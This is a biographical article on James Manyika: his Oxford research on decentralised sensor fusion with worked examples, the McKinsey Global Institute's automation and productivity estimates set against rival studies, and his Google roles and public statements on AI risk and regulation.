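# James Manyika: his career in robotics research, at the McKinsey Global Institute and at Google

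## Schooling in Zimbabwe, doctoral research at Oxford and work at NASA

James Manyika, born in August 1965, is a Zimbabwean-American engineer and business executive. He is a senior vice president at Google and has run its research division, Google Research, since April 2023. He trained in robotics at the University of Oxford and then spent more than two decades at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. There he led the economics research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), and published widely read estimates of what automation would do to jobs. He has also advised the US government and the United Nations on artificial intelligence. The main dates are:

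- 1989: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, University of Zimbabwe
- 1991 to 1993: doctoral research in robotics at Oxford, for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD)
- Mid-1990s: Oxford fellowship and teaching post, visits to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then McKinsey
- 2022: senior vice president at Google
- 2022 to 2025: vice-chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president
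- 2023 to 2024: co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI

### Rhodesia and the University of Zimbabwe

Most public knowledge of Manyika's early life comes from interviews he gave decades later, the fullest of which is in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). Manyika grew up in a segregated Black township in Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe in 1980. His father had gone to the United States in the early 1960s as the country's first Black Fulbright scholar, and had watched rockets take off at Cape Canaveral. He came back talking about space and science, and his son built model planes and machines out of whatever he could find.

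Rhodesia's white-minority government kept the Black majority out of office and white neighbourhoods. From 1971 to 1977 Manyika attended Chitsere primary school in Mbare, the capital's oldest township, according to Bulawayo24's *Mbare boy scales high to rule Google*, a reprinted interview from 2024. After white rule ended in 1980, he was one of the first Black pupils at Prince Edward School, which had educated generations of the white ruling class. De Vynck (2023), in a profile for *The Washington Post*, reported that the new pupils travelled there under police escort, and that Manyika now cites his childhood when he warns about facial recognition. If he entered Prince Edward only after 1980, neither account covers the two or three years after he left primary school.

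He then studied electrical engineering at the University of Zimbabwe, with a good deal of mathematics and computer science, and graduated in 1989. While looking for an undergraduate research project, he met a visitor from Canada who suggested that he build a neural network, and Manyika had to ask what that was.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a curve. One common curve is the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A procedure called backpropagation trains the network by comparing its output with the right answer, working out layer by layer how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifting the weights slightly to reduce it. Manyika told Ford that he learned the sigmoid and backpropagation on this project.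 The psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleagues had made backpropagation widely known only in 1986, so it was still fairly new when Manyika worked with it as an undergraduate in Harare.

His accounts differ on the visitor's academic rank. In Ford's book, the visitor is a visiting researcher from the University of Toronto. In a 2022 interview with the venture capital firm Greylock, Manyika described a postdoc who had been a student of Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto researcher whose work on neural networks later underpinned modern AI. De Vynck wrote that the visitor was a graduate student from Toronto. None of the three accounts includes a name. Their other details (Canada, Hinton's circle, a neural network) are the same or at least compatible.

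### Oxford and the avoided name

Manyika won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for students from abroad to study at Oxford. The scholarship and Rhodesia were both named after Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician. In 2001, the journal *Interventions* published Manyika's essay "Re-encounters: Rhodes, Rhodesia, Schools and Scholarships".

At Oxford, Manyika first took a master's in mathematics and computer science in the Programming Research Group under Tony Hoare, who invented the sorting algorithm Quicksort. He worked on mathematical proofs and on methods for verifying that algorithms do what their designers intend. By then he had given up on becoming an astronaut, but he told Ford that robotics had looked like a way to get near space exploration. In 1991 he began a doctorate in Oxford's Robotics Research Group.

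The group worked on problems that people would now call AI, but its members avoided the term. AI had fallen far short of expectations, and its funding and reputation had collapsed in what researchers call an "AI winter". People at Oxford wrote instead about machine perception, machine learning, robotics or neural networks. Manyika told De Vynck that his advisers warned him against the subject "because no one will take you seriously". His supervisor, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, worked on robots that share information among many sensors, and the two built several autonomous vehicles together.

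### The 1993 thesis

Manyika completed his thesis, *An information-theoretic approach to data fusion and sensor management*, in 1993. Data fusion means combining uncertain readings from several sensors into one better estimate. Sensor management means choosing which sensor to point at what next. Engineers had mostly treated these as separate problems, and had mostly studied systems in which a central computer, or a hierarchy of computers, collected all the data. Some earlier work covered decentralised data fusion, in which each sensor unit computes the estimate itself and shares it with the others, but very little of it dealt with management. Manyika set out to use a single quantity, information, to handle both problems.

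Durrant-Whyte (2001), in a set of course notes titled *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, listed four faults of systems that rely on a central computer. If the centre fails, the whole system fails. Adding a sensor often means reworking the centre as well. The computing load there grows with every new source. Two sensors whose data would be useful to each other can communicate only through a higher level. He defined a decentralised system as one with no central fusion site and no shared communication facility, in which no unit has information about other units except its own neighbours. A network built this way can lose or gain a unit while it is running.

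Without a centre, each unit needs a way of combining data that is simple enough to do locally. The usual measure of how uncertain a reading is is its variance, but the units can work instead with the inverse of variance, called information. A precise sensor has a small variance and so provides a lot of information, and when the errors of different sensors are independent, their information can be added together.

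Suppose sensor A measures the distance to a wall as 10 metres with variance 4, and sensor B measures 12 metres with variance 1. (Variances here are in square metres.) A contributes information of 1/4 = 0.25 and B contributes 1/1 = 1, for a total of 1.25. To get the fused distance, weight each reading by its information and divide by the total:

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 12) / 1.25 = 14.5 / 1.25 = 11.6 metres

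The variance of the fused estimate is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The estimate lies much closer to B's reading because B is the better sensor, but A's poor reading still helped make it more certain than B's reading alone.

For a moving vehicle, an information filter repeats the same sums in matrix form. It is an algebraic rearrangement of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking something that changes over time by alternately predicting its state and correcting the prediction with new readings. In the ordinary Kalman filter, corrections from different sensors at the same moment are correlated because they all start from the same prediction, so they cannot simply be added, as they can in the information form. However, the information form makes the prediction step harder, and information decreases during that step. If the wall in the example were a moving object whose position might drift with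 variance 0.2 before the next reading, the variance would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 and the information would fall from 1.25 to 1.

Fusion settles what to do with readings once they arrive. Manyika's larger concern was which readings to take, and here the measure is entropy, a single number for how spread out a probability distribution is. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution the entropy is ½ ln(2πe × variance), so the gain from a new reading depends only on the ratio of information after to information before:

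gain = ½ ln(information after / information before)

Sensor A alone provides information of 0.25. Adding B raises the total to 1.25, five times as much, for a gain of ½ ln 5 = 0.80 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). Adding a sensor with variance 4 instead would only double the total to 0.5, for a gain of ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, so the system picks B. It can do this before either candidate sensor takes a reading, because in this simple case the gain depends on how precise the sensors are and not on what they measure. In more complicated cases, the system has to average the gain over the possible readings. That average is an expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory, with information as the utility.

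The gain from a sensor also depends on what the system already has. With A and B both in use, the extra variance-4 sensor would add only ½ ln 1.2 = 0.09 nats. This matters when several sensors must divide up the work. Suppose there are two sensors of variance 1 and two landmarks, each already known with variance 4. If both sensors look at the same landmark, the total gain is ½ ln 9 = 1.10 nats. If they look at different landmarks, each gains 0.80 nats, for a total of 1.61. The best choice for one sensor therefore depends on the other's choice, and no central computer assigns them. Manyika considered several ways of reaching a joint decision and settled on an iterative procedure that he compared to bargaining.

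This approach depends on a good model of what each sensor can measure. A large part of the thesis concerned a new tracking sonar, which offers the kind of choice that sensor management needs. Manyika modelled both its physics and the information that its echoes provide. He then tested the method on OxNav, a vehicle still in development at Oxford that had to work out its own position and map its surroundings. Choosing readings by how much information they provided let the vehicle find its position much faster than in earlier published work. The sensors also divided landmarks among themselves, handed them over to one another and cued each other to new ones without a central controller. Because the test used a single unfinished vehicle and compared it with other people's published results, it is good evidence that the method can work but weaker evidence that it works in general.

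Manyika told Ford that the Oxford algorithms were based on neural networks, combined with Kalman filters and the probabilistic networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Neural networks do not appear in the abstract of the thesis. Its tools are probability, information theory and decision theory, which count as part of AI today but which many engineers in 1993 would have classed as estimation and control.

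### Counting the same reading twice

Decentralised systems can count the same evidence twice, a problem Durrant-Whyte's notes treat at length. In the two-sensor example, B sends its reading to A, and A's unit correctly computes 11.6 metres with information 1.25. If A's unit then sends that result back to B, and B's unit treats it as fresh evidence and adds its own reading, the total information becomes 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, and the estimate moves to 26.5/2.25 = 11.8 metres with variance 0.44. Nothing new has been measured, but B's reading has been counted twice, so the estimate has moved towards it and the variance is a little over half what it should be. Durrant-Whyte compared this to the spread of rumours, in which a claim seems better supported each time it is repeated.

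The cure is to subtract whatever the two units already have in common before adding. In the example that is B's original reading, with information 1, so the total is 1.25 + 1 − 1 = 1.25 and the estimate returns to 11.6 metres. In general, for two units i and j with data Zᵢ and Zⱼ about a quantity x,

ln P(x | Zᵢ ∪ Zⱼ) = ln P(x | Zᵢ) + ln P(x | Zⱼ) − ln P(x | Zᵢ ∩ Zⱼ) + constant

where the constant only makes the probabilities sum to one. The last probability covers the shared data. In practice each unit keeps a running record, for every link, of what has already passed along it. This is enough when only one path connects any two units. It breaks down when the network has loops. If A's reading reaches D through both B and C, D's unit cannot in general tell from its own records that the two messages overlap. Durrant-Whyte's notes offer alternative approaches for such networks, but no exact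 cure that relies on local records alone.

### The book, and posts at Oxford, MIT and NASA

The thesis built on earlier papers. Manyika had published on decentralised tracking with Durrant-Whyte and a fellow student, Bobby Rao, in 1991, and a twelve-page conference paper, *Information-theoretic approach to management in decentralized data fusion* (Manyika and Durrant-Whyte, 1992), had addressed the management problem. In 1994 Manyika and Durrant-Whyte turned the work into a book, *Data Fusion and Sensor Management: A Decentralized Information-Theoretic Approach*, which some biographies call *Decentralized Data Fusion*. Judging by the bookseller Alibris's description, the book has the same core as the thesis. It also covers several versions of the information filter for different system layouts and a matching method for classification, which means working out what an object is as well as where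 it is.

Durrant-Whyte later moved to the University of Sydney, where much of the follow-up work was done. One Sydney thesis, *Information-Theoretic Control of Multiple Sensor Platforms*, extended the approach from choosing where a sensor should look to choosing where a team of vehicles should go, with information again as the measure of success. Other researchers used decentralised data fusion to track ground targets from several aircraft at once. Manyika deserves only part of the credit for this, because the architecture was the work of a group around Durrant-Whyte and some of it predated Manyika's thesis. His own contribution is clearest in sensor management, which the field had neglected.

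Manyika stayed on at Oxford for a time as a fellow of Balliol College and a member of the engineering faculty, and taught mathematics, computer science and some of the group's robotics research. His Oxford Internet Institute biography also lists a faculty exchange fellowship at MIT. There he worked with the robotics group and Sea Grant, a project building underwater robots, and got to know the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

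The dates of Manyika's time at NASA are less clear. He was a visiting scientist in the Man Machine Systems group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, California, which builds and runs NASA's planetary probes. It had reason to be interested in his research, since a Mars rover has to map ground that nobody has seen up close. He told Greylock that he spent time at the laboratory after his doctorate, which means after 1993. He cannot have stayed long past the middle of the decade, because he was certainly at McKinsey by 1997. Greylock credits him with more than 27 years at the firm by 2022, which would put his arrival around 1995.

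De Vynck wrote that Manyika contributed to Mars Pathfinder, the mission that landed the small rover Sojourner in July 1997. Ford asked him whether code he had written ran on the rover on Mars. Manyika said yes, but his explanation was less definite. He said he was one of several visiting scientists working on perception and navigation algorithms, some of which "found their way onto the modular and autonomous vehicle systems and other places". Ford let his interviewees revise their answers before publication, so this is probably how Manyika wanted to put it. Neither account names an algorithm or specifies which part of the mission used it. XPRIZE's *Dr. James Manyika* and the Oxford Internet Institute's biography list the laboratory post without dates. The visiting position is well documented. The contribution to Pathfinder is plausible, given the subject of his thesis and the timing, but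 it rests on his own recollection, and its size is unknown.

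## Research at McKinsey on automation, jobs and growth

Manyika moved from robotics to management consulting partly because McKinsey's offer was, as he told Greylock, "an excuse to be in California". A few friends there had an idea for an autonomous car, and others, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, were at Berkeley. He took a leave of absence from his other work and stayed. He also said that very large problems fascinated him and that McKinsey seemed a good place to work on them.

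Manyika's starting date at McKinsey is uncertain. The firm's biography of him, *James Manyika*, does not give it. Greylock says he spent more than 27 years there, and counting back from his departure in January 2022 suggests he started in 1994 or very early 1995. That would overlap with his academic posts, which the leave of absence would explain.

He worked in Silicon Valley, advising the founders and chief executives of technology companies on strategy and growth. He became a senior partner and sat on the Shareholders Council, McKinsey's board. He led MGI for 13 years, as director and later chairman.

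McKinsey set up MGI in 1990 to study the world economy. The firm's partners pay for the research, and MGI takes no commissions from companies or governments, so no client can buy a particular finding. But McKinsey earns fees by helping companies adopt new technology, and a report that values automation in the trillions of dollars is good for that business. Manyika was also advising technology companies while he ran research on how their products would affect the economy. These interests are a good reason to check the assumptions behind MGI's estimates, though they don't make the estimates wrong.

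Two of his earlier publications reached a wide audience. MGI's 2011 report on big data forecast that by 2018 the United States would be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills. *No Ordinary Disruption* (2015), his book with MGI colleagues Richard Dobbs and Jonathan Woetzel, described four forces reshaping the world economy: the growth of cities in emerging markets, faster technological change, ageing populations and denser global connections.

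### How MGI scored 2,000 activities

His best-known work is on automation. In January 2017 Manyika, Michael Chui, Mehdi Miremadi and colleagues published *A Future That Works*. It estimated technical automation potential, the share of working time that existing technology could automate, whether or not anyone adopts it.

They started from a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each job, and split about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. Many activities recur across jobs: nurses and warehouse clerks both record data, for example. They then scored each activity against 18 human capabilities, which fall into five groups:

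- sensory perception
- eight cognitive capabilities, such as recognising patterns, planning and retrieving information
- understanding and producing natural language
- three social and emotional capabilities
- four physical capabilities, such as dexterity and mobility

For each capability, the team judged whether the activity needed it and, if so, whether the required level was below the human median, around it or in the top quarter. They compared those requirements with what machines had already demonstrated in products or laboratories. An activity counted as automatable only if technology was good enough on every capability it required. The team then added up the working time spent on automatable activities.

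A retail salesperson's week shows how the sum works. The hours and verdicts here are invented for illustration.

| Activity | Hours a week | Automatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and advising customers | 14 | No |
| Demonstrating products | 6 | No |
| Processing sales | 10 | Yes |
| Counting and ordering stock | 6 | Yes |
| Tidying displays | 4 | No |

The automatable activities take 16 of 40 hours, so this job's technical automation potential is 40%. A thousand such salespeople would add the equivalent of 400 full-time workers to the national total, although a machine could not do any of their jobs in full.

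An estimated half of all working time across the world economy could be automated. Fewer than 5% of occupations were fully automatable, but machines could take over at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. The share of working time that could be automated was 81% for physical work in predictable settings such as assembly lines, 69% for processing data, 64% for collecting data, 18% for applying expertise and 9% for managing people.

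These results depend on treating a job as a set of separate activities, each done to the standard a human now meets. They also depend on judgement about what counts as a demonstrated capability. For example, a robot that folds towels slowly in a laboratory helps to raise the score even if laundries would not buy it.

In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, an interview from May 2026, the journalist Casey Newton put MGI's share of fully automatable occupations at about 10%, though the 2017 report had put it below 5%. Manyika did not correct the figure and answered with a looser test, saying that the share of occupations in which machines could do 90% of the tasks was "still under 10%". His figure and the 2017 report's can both be right, because an occupation that is 92% automatable would count only under his looser test.

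### Why other estimates came out so differently

Four years before MGI's report, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. MGI's figure for the United States was similar, at 46%, but it measured technical automation potential rather than the share of employment at high risk.

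Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations, so all bookkeepers, for example, received the same rating. At a workshop, machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine traits that make work hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The classifier estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne classed everyone in an occupation above 70% as high-risk.

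Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged that step in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did. People with the same job title did quite different things, and many in occupations rated as high-risk spent time on group work or face-to-face dealings that machines handled badly. Once Arntz and colleagues allowed for this, the share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%. In a 2018 OECD paper, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used more countries and finer job categories, and estimated the share at 14% across 32 countries.

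| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US workers in occupations with over a 70% chance of being automatable | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | US workers whose own tasks put them above 70% | 9% |
| MGI, by activity | US working time that existing technology could take over | 46% |
| MGI, by occupation | Occupations that existing technology could take over completely | under 5% |

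Most of the gap comes from whether a study counts working time or jobs. If 100 workers each spend exactly half the week on automatable activities, MGI's method gives 50%, while a count of jobs above a 70% threshold gives zero, even though the technology is the same. Neither figure is the number of people who will lose their jobs.

### From what is possible to what happens by 2030

Economists' main objection to all these estimates is that technical feasibility does not predict adoption. A company automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, which is often not the case. Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere tested this for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). They estimated the cost of building and running a system for each visual task, and found that the tasks worth automating at 2024 prices accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks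 that computer vision could do.

MGI had anticipated the objection and included a separate model of timing in *A Future That Works*, in which feasibility was only the first of five factors. The others were the cost of building and installing a system, the supply and price of labour, benefits beyond saved wages, and acceptance by regulators and the public. In the model, companies began to adopt a system once it cost less than local wages, so automation came earlier in Germany than in India. Adoption then started slowly, rose rapidly and levelled off, as it had with earlier technologies, which had taken between eight and 28 years to become nearly universal. MGI estimated that half of the work activities done in 2017 would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years.

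*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, published later in 2017, used the same method to estimate how much of this automation would happen by 2030. In the slowest scenario, automation would displace almost nobody. In the fastest, it would displace 30% of the world's working hours, equivalent to 800 million full-time workers. The midpoint was 15%, or 400 million workers.

The team then estimated how many jobs would come from growth. Rising incomes, care for ageing populations and spending on technology would raise demand for labour. Governments and companies could raise it further by promoting more investment in infrastructure and energy, and a shift of unpaid housework and childcare into paid work. The combined estimate was 555 million to 890 million jobs, enough to outweigh the losses, but 75 million to 375 million people would still have to change occupation.

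The reassuring total therefore depends on the assumptions that incomes keep growing as forecast and that displaced workers find new work fairly quickly. In MGI's simulations for the United States, slow re-employment raised unemployment and held down wages. MGI's wide range for displacement fairly reflects the uncertainty, but almost any outcome in 2030 will fall inside it, which makes the model very hard to prove wrong.

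The report also drew on history. MIT Sloan's October 2026 article *AI and jobs* describes a talk in which Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, used Manyika's figures on the personal computer. By those figures, it eliminated 3.5 million US jobs, in work such as typewriter manufacturing and clerical support, and created 19 million. The count of jobs created is generous, because most were in occupations that use computers, such as call-centre work and financial analysis, and some of those jobs would have existed anyway.

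### The $13 trillion estimate

Manyika has usually based his economic case for AI on productivity. An economy's output grows when more people work or when each worker produces more. He told Greylock that because ageing slows workforce growth, most future growth has to come from productivity, and so from technology.

MGI tried to put a value on this in two ways, one of which was to collect examples. A 2018 study of more than 400 uses of AI in business estimated their potential value at $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year. Manyika later recalled the figure to Greylock as "at least six trillion dollars", slightly above that range.

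The other was a simulation of the world economy, McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), built up from the behaviour of individual companies. The team used surveys to estimate how fast firms would take up five kinds of AI, including computer vision, natural language processing and advanced machine learning. They expected about 70% of companies to be using at least one kind by 2030, but fewer than half to have fully absorbed all five. In the simulation, substituting machines for labour added the most to world output, about 11%, and new and better products added about 7%. Trade in data and reinvested profits added smaller amounts. From these gains the team deducted the cost of installing the systems and retraining workers, and the spending lost when people were out of work.

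The net gain was about 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Compounded from 2018 to 2030, that would make world output about 16% larger than it would otherwise be, or about $13 trillion on an economy of about $80 trillion. The total depends heavily on the speed of adoption. If slower adoption reduced the extra growth to 0.6 points a year, the gain would be about $6 trillion.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed from the computer-vision study that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and with an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over the whole decade. MGI's model implies a larger gain than that every year. Acemoglu left out new products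 and most of the wider effects that MGI counted, and his estimate of affected tasks reflects the language models of 2023, which later systems have far surpassed, so his figure is probably too low. But MGI's figure depended on companies rebuilding their operations around AI at a pace that had not shown up in the world's growth figures by 2026, when Manyika told Platformer that "we've yet to see the productivity gains" at the level of the whole economy.

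### Revisions since he left

MGI has raised its estimates since Manyika's departure. *McKinsey Report Forecasts Trillions in Global Economic Growth Driven by Generative AI* (Catacora, 2023) reports that MGI analyzed 850 occupations and projected that half of work activities would be automated between 2030 and 2060. The midpoint, 2045, was about ten years earlier than in its 2017 estimate. MGI also estimated that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and code, would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. Its estimate of the share of working time that could technically be automated rose from about half to between 60% and 70%.

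Language was the main reason. The 2017 team had correctly identified it as a bottleneck, but expected machines to match the median person at understanding natural language in 2027 at the earliest. In 2023 MGI judged that they already had. The potential to automate the application of expertise, one of the safest kinds of work in the original report, rose by 34 percentage points. Educated office workers, who had ranked among the least exposed to automation, therefore moved towards the most exposed end of the ranking.

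In November 2025 MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. This estimate covers only the United States, so it does not show a decline from the earlier worldwide estimate of 60% to 70%.

Manyika told Platformer that machines could reliably manage tasks of 30 seconds or a minute in 2017, and some of four hours or more by May 2026. But he thinks the share of whole occupations that can be automated has barely changed, because most jobs contain tasks that depend on one another. Suppose a report takes an hour to draft and an hour to check. If a machine cuts the drafting to one minute but a person still has to do the checking, the work takes 61 minutes instead of 120, and even faster drafting can't bring it below an hour. He says labour economists disagree mostly about whether the share of occupations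 that are more than 90% automatable will be nearer 2% or 10% in the next decade.

This explains why whole jobs survive, but the number of people in them may still fall. If each report takes half the time and customers want no more reports than before, a firm needs half as many writers. Manyika answers that demand often grows when something gets cheaper. He expects this to happen with software, where he sees an enormous amount still to build, but concedes that it will not happen with every activity.

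### The evidence on young workers, and the bet

The most discussed evidence so far that AI harms employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

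Manyika doubts that AI was the cause. He told Platformer that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and well before most companies were using it. He attributes most of the decline to monetary policy and the aftermath of the pandemic, with perhaps "a tiny sliver" due to AI. The timing is a fair point about how the decline started, but it does less to explain why the gap between younger and older workers kept widening into 2025. The Stanford team also compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole company equally. Higher interest rates could still lead firms to cut junior posts first, however.

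Broader data are closer to his view. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the overall US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring among the young. As of spring 2026, it was unclear whether entry-level hiring was an early warning of wider job losses.

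Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a far worse outcome for workers is likely. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that earlier machines replaced particular skills, so workers could move to similar jobs, but AI is improving at nearly all mental work at once and faster than people can retrain. He also argues that developers quickly fix the weak spots in each generation of models. If he is right, the tasks that AI cannot yet do, which in Manyika's analysis keep jobs from being fully automated, will protect those jobs only temporarily.

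Newton asked Manyika about Amodei's forecast and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft that all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months. Manyika offered to bet against anyone who said half of jobs would be gone in the next two years. Some people had predicted the same thing two years earlier, he said, and "two years is up".

He would very probably win that bet, but it is easier to win than a bet against Amodei, whose forecast covers only entry-level office jobs and runs until 2030. Suleyman had told the *Financial Times* that February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks. That could happen without mass unemployment, given Manyika's own distinction between tasks and jobs. Manyika named no stake and did not define what would count as a lost job.

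Newton asked Manyika how he kept his views as an economist separate from his role as an executive at a company that sells AI. Manyika replied that as a computer scientist he expects extraordinary change very quickly, but as an economist he expects it to reach the labour market slowly. He has held the economist's view since well before he joined Google. The 2017 reports already described jobs being lost, gained and changed, and in 2022 he told Greylock not to worry about a jobless future "for the next few decades".

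Manyika worries about people who have to change jobs. At MGI he studied the "China shock", the loss of US manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. He puts the loss at about four million jobs, while the best-known academic estimates are nearer two million. Either figure is small for an economy the size of America's, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns and trades, and he thinks the government did far too little for the people there. To help workers affected by AI, he wants more training, other support for people moving between occupations, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job.

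## Google since 2022: his responsibilities and his public positions on AI risk

Manyika left McKinsey in January 2022 because AI, the field he had trained in, was advancing again. Neural networks had brought large gains in image recognition and translation, and he told De Vynck that he was "itching to go back" to AI research after years of writing about it from outside. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had tried to recruit him before, and this time Manyika accepted the job.

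Manyika was Google's first senior vice president for technology and society. De Vynck describes the post as part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika explained Google's work to academics, think tanks, journalists and officials, told its executives how their products were affecting the outside world, and reported directly to Pichai. Robison (2022), in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, quoted him telling a conference that his job was "not so much to monitor" as to help Google's teams build useful technology responsibly. Neither journalist says he had the power to stop a launch.

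### What he runs

Manyika's job grew in April 2023, when Google merged Google Brain, the best-known AI group in its research division, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined Google DeepMind and its core AI research. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on climate, health care, privacy, quantum computing and AI responsibility.

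A year later, in an April 2024 memo to staff titled *Building for our AI future*, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams in Manyika's division to Google DeepMind. He also moved the division's Responsible AI teams there, to put them closer to the models. Other responsibility teams had already joined a central Trust and Safety group, where Google was putting more money into testing. Since then, most of the people who check Google's main models for harm have worked outside Manyika's division, although he still speaks publicly about AI safety more than almost anyone else at the company.

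In late 2026 he oversees:

- Google Research, which works on computing systems, machine learning and algorithms, and applied science; Pichai made Yossi Matias its dedicated leader in 2024, reporting to Manyika
- the Quantum AI team, which builds quantum computers
- Google Labs, which releases experimental products such as the study tool Learn About
- Technology & Society, the group he was hired to lead

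Manyika does not run Google DeepMind or its Gemini models, though DeepMind's work overlaps with that of Google Research more than the organisation chart suggests. Google Research counts making generative models more efficient and more factual among its main results for 2025. He doesn't run Google's lobbying either. When the host of a talk at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, introduced him in December 2024 as the company's link to governments, Manyika said that a colleague led public affairs and that he "only" dabbled.

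In August 2026 Google reorganised again. Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the executives who worked out the phrase "bold and responsible" with Manyika, left to start a company. Pichai's and Hassabis's memos to staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, mention neither Manyika nor Google Research. In late September, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) gave Manyika's title as senior vice president of research, labs, technology and society, the same as in June.

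So Manyika's formal duties appear not to have changed, but his ambassadorial role may still shrink in practice. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally" and would now give his full attention to shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Manyika often talks about the same subject.

### How he describes the dangers

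Manyika's first long statement on AI risk after joining Google was his introduction to the spring 2022 volume of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He was guest editor of the volume, which was about AI and society. The introduction, "Getting AI Right", begins with a scene from the film *Ex Machina* and presents powerful general AI as both exciting and worrying. He quotes Stuart Russell, his friend from Berkeley, who expects the arrival of such AI to be the biggest event in human history.

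At Chatham House, Manyika described four kinds of AI risk. A system can perform badly, for example by producing fabricated or unsafe answers. People can misuse a system that works, and he said these could include companies and governments as well as terrorists and "two people in a garage". AI can also change education, work and other institutions in ways that nobody chose. Finally, people could lose control of it.

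He said he didn't think "we're anywhere close" to losing control of AI, but that even a 0.0001% chance of it would justify working on the problem now. He offered the number as an illustration, not an estimate. Still, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which is enough to justify some research.

But that argument is weaker than a one-sentence statement he had signed in May 2023. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million would have little reason to rank it beside nuclear war, which most people consider far likelier. Manyika could answer that the ranking also depends on how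 bad the outcome would be. He has not given a probability of his own, so it's hard to tell how worried he is.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. They draw an analogy with major transitions in biology and history, such as the origin of multicellular life and the growth of human culture, which came from many units working together. On this view, people must learn to govern a network of agents and humans. If this is right, safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss dangers that arise only in a group. But the argument rests on an analogy, and a single very capable model could still be dangerous by itself.

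By autumn 2026 Manyika's tone was graver than it had been at Chatham House. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported a Bloomberg interview in which Manyika said that "the dangers have always been real" and that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

That rule would be demanding if it could be applied, but applying it requires a measure of capability, a measure of how well a company can manage the risks, and an agreed response when capability outpaces risk management. Kanchwala's account contains none of these. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, comes closer because it describes specific levels of dangerous capability and the protections each should have. But Hassabis's laboratory wrote that framework, and Manyika does not administer it. Pichai's August memo,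 sent about two months before Kanchwala's report, is also in tension with the rule, since he told the Google DeepMind staff, "We have to continue to move fast."

### What he wants from regulation

Manyika has welcomed regulation since his first year at Google. In December 2022 he told Robison's conference audience that many people in the industry would "embrace" it, because somebody has to decide when the use of these systems is appropriate. When someone at Chatham House asked whether technology bosses who say they welcome regulation mean it, he replied that he couldn't speak for the whole industry, but that Google thought AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well.

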